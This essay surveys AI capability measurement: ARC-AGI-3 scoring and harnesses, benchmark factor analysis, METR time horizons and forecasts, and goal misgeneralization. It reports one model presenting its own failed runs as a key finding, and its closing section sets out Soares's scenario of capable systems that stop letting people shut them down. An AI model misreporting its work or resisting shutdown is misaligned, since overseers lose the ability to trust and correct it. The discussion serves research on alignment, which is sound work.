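Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be that the largest shape changes colour. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, so that specialized knowledge helps little.

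According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer immediately have done badly for years. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3, did much better. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine more rules and take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

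The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24 percent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85 percent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Competitors' systems have to run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra, a large commercial model, scored 95.8 percent (ARC Prize, *Results*).

The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3, which received the grids as digits. The prompt didn't mention colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle, but it does indicate that the model was at least partly prepared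 for the format.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. A player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

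In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The direction the container faces determines which side takes the colour. The player has to copy a target picture shown in the top left corner. None of this is hard once you know it. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished it, and two never got past the second level.

The designers tried to make every game new. To check this, they counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. They published only 25 games and made the other 110 harder and deliberately different.

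The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If the AI finishes a level in *a* moves, and the median person who finished it needed *h*, then:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the median person gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last and add up to 21. An AI that plays as efficiently as the median person but completes only the first three levels therefore scores 6/21, or 29 percent.

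### What 100 percent means

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another.

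The pseudonymous critic momom2 objected in *momom2's Shortform* that the foundation had chosen a measure that guarantees a high human score and penalizes anything lower. The objection has some merit, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it, and an AI that finished every level in three times the baseline number of moves would score only 11 percent. Scores below 1 percent therefore made models look further behind a typical person than they were. For the same reason, a score near 100 percent is well above what a typical person would get.

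The people may not have been trying their hardest, though. They received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game and trying another. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes the same criticism of the previous test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but the rest still had an incentive to abandon hard games.

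### From under 1 percent to 100

In the spring of 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had by its fourth move identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint, but it never inferred that it should turn the container before dipping it. GPT-5.5 misidentified the same game as a sand simulation and another as the arcade game Breakout. In a third game, Opus finished the first level with a wrong hypothesis about what clicking did, then failed the second because it kept acting on that hypothesis.

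These mistakes resemble those on the altered riddles, where models gave a familiar answer because the wording was familiar. Here, models treated the game as one they already knew because it looked familiar. The replays also address part of the objection about scoring, because they show that these models did not understand the game and were not just slow at it.

Scores rose within months. The *standard harness* lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while a *provider adapter* uses the model provider's own memory features.

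| Model | Date of result in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

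ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game. For instance, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. Once a model understood the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they could finish.

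Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. The score counts what a player does in the game but not how long it thinks, so it reflects Astra's efficient use of experience but not its heavy use of computation. Astra had also learned from a vast amount of text before its first move. Chollet's definition requires a correction for such prior learning, and the games correct for it only by avoiding words, numbers and familiar objects.

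### Had the models practised?

Models released after March 2026 may have trained on games of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, whose developers could have known the format. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, and found that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

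Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 did improve across Witness, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Practice with similar games probably accounts for some of the rise. But a model that has practised on other games still has to discover the rules of these ones, as does a person who grew up with video games. Such practice would weaken the claim that the models faced a wholly new type of task, though it would not mean they were recalling solutions, as long as the private games stayed private.

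### Is the memory part of the mechanism?

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, but at its highest effort setting it scored 62.7 percent in one and 98.6 percent in the other. (The 99.9 percent score came from a slightly lower setting.) Whether it plays like a skilled person or fails more than a third of the test depends on whether we count its memory as part of the system.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that it had switched on two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarized old material instead of dropping it. Sol then finished all six levels of the game cd82. No leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

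OpenAI's overall figure was 38.3 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with an official score of 7.8 percent, which would be a fivefold rise. The tripling in OpenAI's title fits better with the 13.3 percent that Sol had scored on the easier public games, so the comparison with Opus 5's 30.2 percent is probably not like for like.

In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost.

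The adapter is a fair addition to the test because it contains nothing about containers or paint and gives the model only what the model itself worked out earlier. A Turing machine also depends on its tape, but we don't credit the tape with the computation. The adapter also brings the model closer to the conditions of the people in the study, who could remember why they had made their last move. Astra's scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, mostly because it lacked access to its own earlier reasoning. With that reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort setting, even the one with no extended reasoning.

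Some other harnesses contribute more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. They reached 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing any weights. They also reran games with low scores on the second model and kept the better result. The researchers supplied a good method of investigation, so part of the credit belongs to them.

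Help designed for a few tasks can be almost useless on others. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness on a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. A model helped in this way comes close to Descartes' picture of a machine with a particular disposition for each particular action.

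The standard harness still tests a useful skill, deciding what information to keep. The model can write down whatever it likes, so the harness doesn't wipe its memory, and a low score means that the model chose its notes badly. Models need this skill for any long job, because the job eventually produces more material than they can read at once. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 has come closest so far, with 81.2 percent.

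### Why a perfect score is not general intelligence

The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but did not call the model AGI. Its reason was that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, so they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Each of these features makes learning easier. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, so one careful observation can establish a rule. A doctor who sees a patient improve after taking a drug learns much less, because the patient might have recovered anyway. Because the goal is fixed, the end of a level confirms success, whereas much of life offers no such confirmation. The games also don't change between moves, so a model can think for an hour about what to do next without the situation changing.

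Agents have done less well at research, which is more open-ended. R&D World describes agents that worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They read the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and the papers received scores that amounted to rejection. During the six days, the agents got no signal that they had chosen the wrong question, whereas in a game they would have been unable to reach the next level.

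According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

### A body to control

The games involve no physical action, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The models had some practice episodes first.

Even a high score on such a test would be weak evidence of how models would act in unforeseen situations, because the models had practised and a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers included.

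How a model is connected to a robot matters as much as the harness does in the games. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but that they can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller, a separate network that has already learned to move the robot. Anthropic concludes that today's leading models can't control a humanoid without such a controller.

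Descartes would have accepted this division of labour, since he left much of the work of moving human limbs to the body's machinery. A person who decides to cross a room doesn't work out the angle of each knee, so needing a controller doesn't show that a model lacks general reasoning. It does limit what the whole system can do, because a model that correctly concludes that it should crawl under a table can't do so if the controller has only learned to walk.

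### A closed freeway

A driverless car on public roads will sooner or later meet a situation that nobody planned for. Its overall crash rate would reveal little about how it copes, because most driving is ordinary. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 95 in ordinary conditions and 5 in strange ones. Over the same distance, a driverless car with a tenth as many crashes in ordinary conditions but twice as many in strange ones would have 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 crashes, about 80 percent fewer than the human drivers. These numbers are invented, and real driverless cars may well be safer than people in strange conditions too, but we can't learn that from the overall crash rate.

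Such a car might reach a freeway closed for construction, where police are holding back traffic. Going around a stopped vehicle is usually sensible, for instance when it has broken down. But when a police car is blocking the lanes, the driver has to understand that somebody wants the traffic to stop, and most people see this at once without having practised it. A car that went around the police would be repeating a familiar action in a situation that only looked familiar.

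People also drive into closed roads, sometimes while drunk. But their mistakes are mostly independent, while cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same time. A weakness that would be minor in one driver can therefore be serious in a fleet, even if the fleet's average record is much better than human drivers'.

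## What does this imply for forecasts of general capability?

People who forecast AI have to predict how models will do at work that nobody has tested them on. This is like predicting how a driverless car will handle a closed road from its record on ordinary ones, but on a larger scale. Such a record is a poor guide, so their predictions depend on how they think a model's abilities are connected.

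### One faculty or many skills

If ability is a single general faculty, as Descartes thought reason was, improving it in one domain should improve it in the others. A model that got better at proving theorems should also get better at scheduling hospital shifts, even if its developers never trained it to do so. Progress could also be sudden, because one discovery about how the faculty works would improve every ability at once.

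The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is so general. Participants in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, an online discussion, interpret him as saying that AI improves through many mostly independent advances. On this view, each skill needs its own data and effort, so abilities grow where developers work on them, and no single discovery makes a big difference.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a similar disagreement about people. Some evolutionary psychologists regard the mind as a collection of inherited programs for jobs such as recognizing faces and choosing mates. The essay argues instead that people learn nearly all their abilities through one general learning system. It cites an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That part learned to process images, though not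 quite as well as the part that normally does so.

A general learning method can produce many separate skills. Gradient descent works the same way on chess games as on legal contracts, yet a network trained only on chess will be useless with contracts. Networks also handle new combinations better when their training data are more varied. So we can't tell which view leads to better forecasts from developers' use of one method for everything.

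### A general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now look for a similar factor in language models. In the simplest version:

score on a test = λ × g + remainder

Here g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and the remainder is specific to the test. If we rescale g and the scores to have a variance of 1, λ² is the share of the variation in the test's scores that g explains. The correlation between two tests is the product of their λs, so tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this with an alternative in which every benchmark measures an unrelated ability and all the correlations are zero.

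Models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90 percent across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical studies of people. Earlier results were less uniform, according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three related factors in 29 models, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variation, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

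A forecaster who knows a model's score on one of these benchmarks can therefore make a reasonable guess at its scores on the others, but the guess can still be badly wrong. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a set of programming problems and scores on a test of difficult general knowledge, though the analysis included correlations based on as few as five models.

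Guessing is also harder among the leading models because they are close in overall ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* divides this score by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 points to 164, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Someone who used the overall score to choose between them for writing software would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

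### Dentists and bakeries

Factor analysis of language models describes how models differ from one another, and we can't infer from it what happens inside any of them. Similarly, towns with more dentists tend to have more bakeries, because large towns have more of both. A single factor, the size of the town, would explain most of the variation in the two numbers, but it doesn't follow that one institution in each town does both jobs.

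Suppose ten skills share nothing inside a network, and every developer spreads its training budget evenly over all ten. If differences in budget account for three quarters of the variation in each skill, and unrelated causes account for the rest, a factor analysis will find one factor that explains 75 percent of the variation. This matches the figure for the 156 models, even though the networks in this example have no general faculty.

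Something like this probably explains part of the real result. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Size is only a rough measure of what a developer put into a model, so the total influence of data, computation and effort may well be larger. The benchmarks may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75 percent partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

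A better test would be to improve a model in one domain and measure how its performance changes in others. Developers come close to this when they focus training on particular subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both subjects, and computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

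A single faculty should have improved there too, so this result favours Hanson's view, but only modestly. Epoch AI had about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

### Ability in human hours

Many forecasts of general capability extrapolate a different measure, the *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The calculation leaves out the model's own working time, so a model with a horizon of eight hours doesn't necessarily work for eight hours.

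Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the method. METR had software engineers attempt 228 tasks, usually about four times each, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

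Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The number α represents the model's ability, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the time at which log₂ t = α/β. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists horizons for 80 percent success. At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.4, so if β is 0.7, the 80 percent horizon is about two doublings shorter than the 50 percent horizon, or a quarter as long.

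METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that growth sped up within that period, with a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. It also reported that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

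Models improve much more slowly when they can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks from various domains and found that GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes without a chain of thought. That horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the figures suggest that much of the rapid growth comes from models getting better at working through long problems, and less from better immediate answers.

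### Extending the line by a year

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). At that pace, a horizon of 27 hours would reach about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach only about 89 hours, or just over two working weeks.

The larger figure assumes that the current pace will hold. Nguyen and Fithian accept that growth has been exponential but point out that this is only an observed pattern, since release dates play no part in fitting the curves. The pace has already changed more than once. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put it at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by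 then.

Forecasters have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August, but this didn't happen. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that guess much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already estimated at about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to Cotra's January guess, though METR had changed the tasks in between.

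The extrapolation also depends on accurate human times. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. It found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

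A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would make a milestone arrive only about four months earlier or later. An error in the doubling time would change the forecast more. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger engineers did the harder tasks, which could cause such an error by making the times for those tasks too short compared with the rest.

Finally, a tenfold increase in task length may not always represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows how hard the step from 27 hours to 270 will be. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. No scale of AI capability has equal units, as the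 Celsius scale does, so whether progress looks exponential or sudden depends partly on the scale.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's 27-hour time horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also summarizes METR's results on tasks that require judgement. The models designed no new AI tests that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So the models' judgement is also improving, though from a lower level.

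Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Astra ran one experiment with so little room for answers that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable usually made an acceptable one on the first attempt.

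In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on this ordinary office work, although the two were nearly level on Epoch AI's own index, which is built from benchmarks. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that one number captures what matters about a model, but the study covers only a few kinds of work at one organization.

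Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Fable 5.2 almost matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but falls well behind people in important parts of many of them. He calls this combination "Jagged AGI". A person still has to find and repair the weak parts, which limits how much work the model saves.

### The record inside OpenAI

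OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks from employees without human help. They succeed 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The gap is only weak evidence for Hanson's view, because a system with a single faculty would also do better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

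EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures by length of task. METR's curve makes it possible to turn them into rough time horizons, if we treat each group of tasks as having one typical length:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
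| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A horizon of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Real tasks often come with vague instructions and depend on knowledge that colleagues share, and some may be impossible. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

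In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes from such data that influential forecasts are far too high. He finds that horizons at 80 percent success extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's for matching models. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

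The table supports Naam at 80 percent success but not at 50 percent. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. At that rate, agents would complete half of OpenAI's eight-hour tasks about nine months after October. The 80 percent horizon barely moved, and at its rate it would take more than seven years to reach eight hours. This slower forecast is especially fragile because the estimated 80 percent horizon, 16 minutes, is far outside the range of tasks in the data. If agents had completed 33 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the estimate would have been 24 minutes.

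The relevant horizon depends on the work. An agent that succeeds half the time may be enough for a researcher who can quickly recognize a good result, but someone who would have to redo the whole task to find the mistakes needs far greater reliability.

### Sudden progress without a single faculty

Rapid change is possible on Hanson's view too. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the work is useless unless it meets them all, and a model meets each one 90 percent of the time. If its failures are independent, it succeeds on 35 percent of attempts. Raising each rate to 98 percent raises success to 82 percent. An employer would notice a sudden change, although the model only became slightly better at ten separate things. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1 percent to 100 percent within months therefore does not prove a general faculty.

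If progress depends on the effort that developers put into thousands of separate skills, AI systems that do AI research could also speed it up by adding to that effort. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September report in the same series, *Research acceleration* (2026). But it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many bottlenecks. If agents made half of the work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, research would take 55 percent of the original time, so it would go only 1.8 times as fast. People still do much of the remaining work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

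### When "never" turns out to be wrong

An argument that machines can't do something is also a forecast. Two such forecasts, by Descartes and by Landgrebe and Smith, failed when language models learned to hold ordinary conversations.

Each argument ruled out one way of building a machine and relied on the assumption that no other would work. Forecasters can make this mistake even when the proof is sound. For example, transformers can't solve some problems in a single pass but can solve them by writing out intermediate steps. Anyone who predicts failure from a limit on one part of a system should also ask whether engineers can work around that limit.

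Disproving a claim that machines can never do something does not show that they will do it soon. Turing's universal machine undermined Descartes' premise in 1936, but anyone who then expected talking machines to arrive shortly would have waited more than eighty years. Turing's result showed that the old obstacle was not a law of nature, but it did not establish how much data and computation a talking machine would need, or when anyone could afford them.

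Failed claims that AI can't do something are also easier to count than correct ones, because a system refutes a failed claim on a particular day by doing the thing, while no single event confirms a correct claim. Descartes' failure therefore doesn't show that every remaining doubt about AI will soon be proved wrong. For a doubt about judgement, the change in METR's rating of test design over one year is much better evidence.

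## Why might abilities generalize while values do not?

Forecasts of general capability concern what models will be able to do. How models use their abilities also depends on their *trained values*, the dispositions training gives them to prefer some things and refuse others. A model needs the same skill to find a weakness in a bank's software whether it then reports the weakness or exploits it. Researchers call a model *aligned* if its values match the ones its developers intended, and some argue that a model could become a general reasoner without being aligned.

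The argument starts from a difference between beliefs and goals. If a delivery robot wrongly believes that a bridge is open, it drives there, finds the bridge closed and can revise its belief. Now suppose that its beliefs are right but its goal is wrong. It aims to leave each parcel at the nearest door, when its designers wanted the parcel to reach the person named on it. The robot gets to the nearest door as it expected, so nothing it observes contradicts its beliefs, and it has no reason to count the delivery as a mistake even though the customer will.

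Training can correct a wrong goal, but only if that goal lowers the reward in at least one training case.

### Two goals with the same reward

Suppose a video game gives 10 points for reaching a coin, and in every training level the coin is at the right-hand end. An agent can do equally well by aiming for the coin or for the end of the level:

| Position of the coin | Points if the agent wants the coin | Points if it wants the right-hand end |
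|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end, as in training | 10 | 10 |
| On a ledge halfway along, in a new level | 10 | 0 |

More training levels of the same kind would not help, just as more points between −3 and 3 did not teach a network how x² continues. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this kind of selection to Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Roughly:

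odds after a training step = odds before it × relative success of the two goals

If both goals earn the same reward, their relative success is 1 and the odds never change, so the goal the network was more likely to pick up at the start remains more likely. If a few levels have the coin somewhere else, the coin goal does slightly better. A relative success of 1.01 at each step would multiply the odds in its favour by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

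### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves. After training on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, the agent got through new levels competently. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

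In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This differs from a loss of ability. Langosco and colleagues used a simple grid world to calculate the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed routine. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck because its starting point had moved. The difference matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do a lot of damage, while an agent that gets stuck is unlikely to.

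"Reach the right-hand end" may not describe the agent's goal correctly either, since the agent might have been trying to touch the wall there. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent had evidently learned two different substitutes for the coin.

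Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the top right corner as a guide until training had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

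Varying the levels usefully requires knowing which two things to separate, which is much easier with coins and walls than with honesty and flattery. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that relies less on such knowledge. Its agent earned rewards only for coins at the right-hand end. It then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards in those levels, and generalized to pursuing the coin.

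### Are the learned goals predictable?

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in training had indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a pattern in such choices. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, in that a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to set the scores.

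Shape usually mattered more than colour here, and the agents' choices also depended on their training history. Features that agents had learned to value in the first stage kept some of their value after the second. An agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would value black less than if the two objects had different shapes, because it was already earning the reward by pursuing crosses. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences.

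Although these networks are tiny, the results make the problem look more manageable. More than one goal can fit the same training reward, but the network's design and the order of training narrow the possibilities in ways researchers can partly predict.

### Soares's claim

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, made the most influential version of the argument in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicted that capabilities would generalize further than alignment. He thought an AI system would at some point begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its apparently good values would not carry over. He called this moment a "sharp left turn".

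Soares argues that abilities generalize because many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so training on any of them pulls a system towards those ways. Arithmetic, for example, works for both apples and rockets. But accurate thinking serves any goal, so Soares calls the goal a "free parameter" and sees no comparable force that would pull it towards what the system's developers want.

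He imagines a company that trains its systems in many simulated games. They learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, to leave the Minecraft landscape intact, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the systems become far more capable and stop letting people shut them down, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches them off.

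*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion by defining general intelligence as the ability to find a way to an outcome in any environment. On this account, every use of that ability needs an objective as an input, and the objective can be anything. Descartes' universal instrument would have the same property, since a tool that works in all situations can serve good or bad purposes. A general reasoner could therefore have bad values, though this doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one that does.

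The essay also claims that general intelligence is all or nothing, so lessons from weaker systems would stop applying once a system had it. This fits poorly with the evidence so far, because models have become more general gradually and unevenly.

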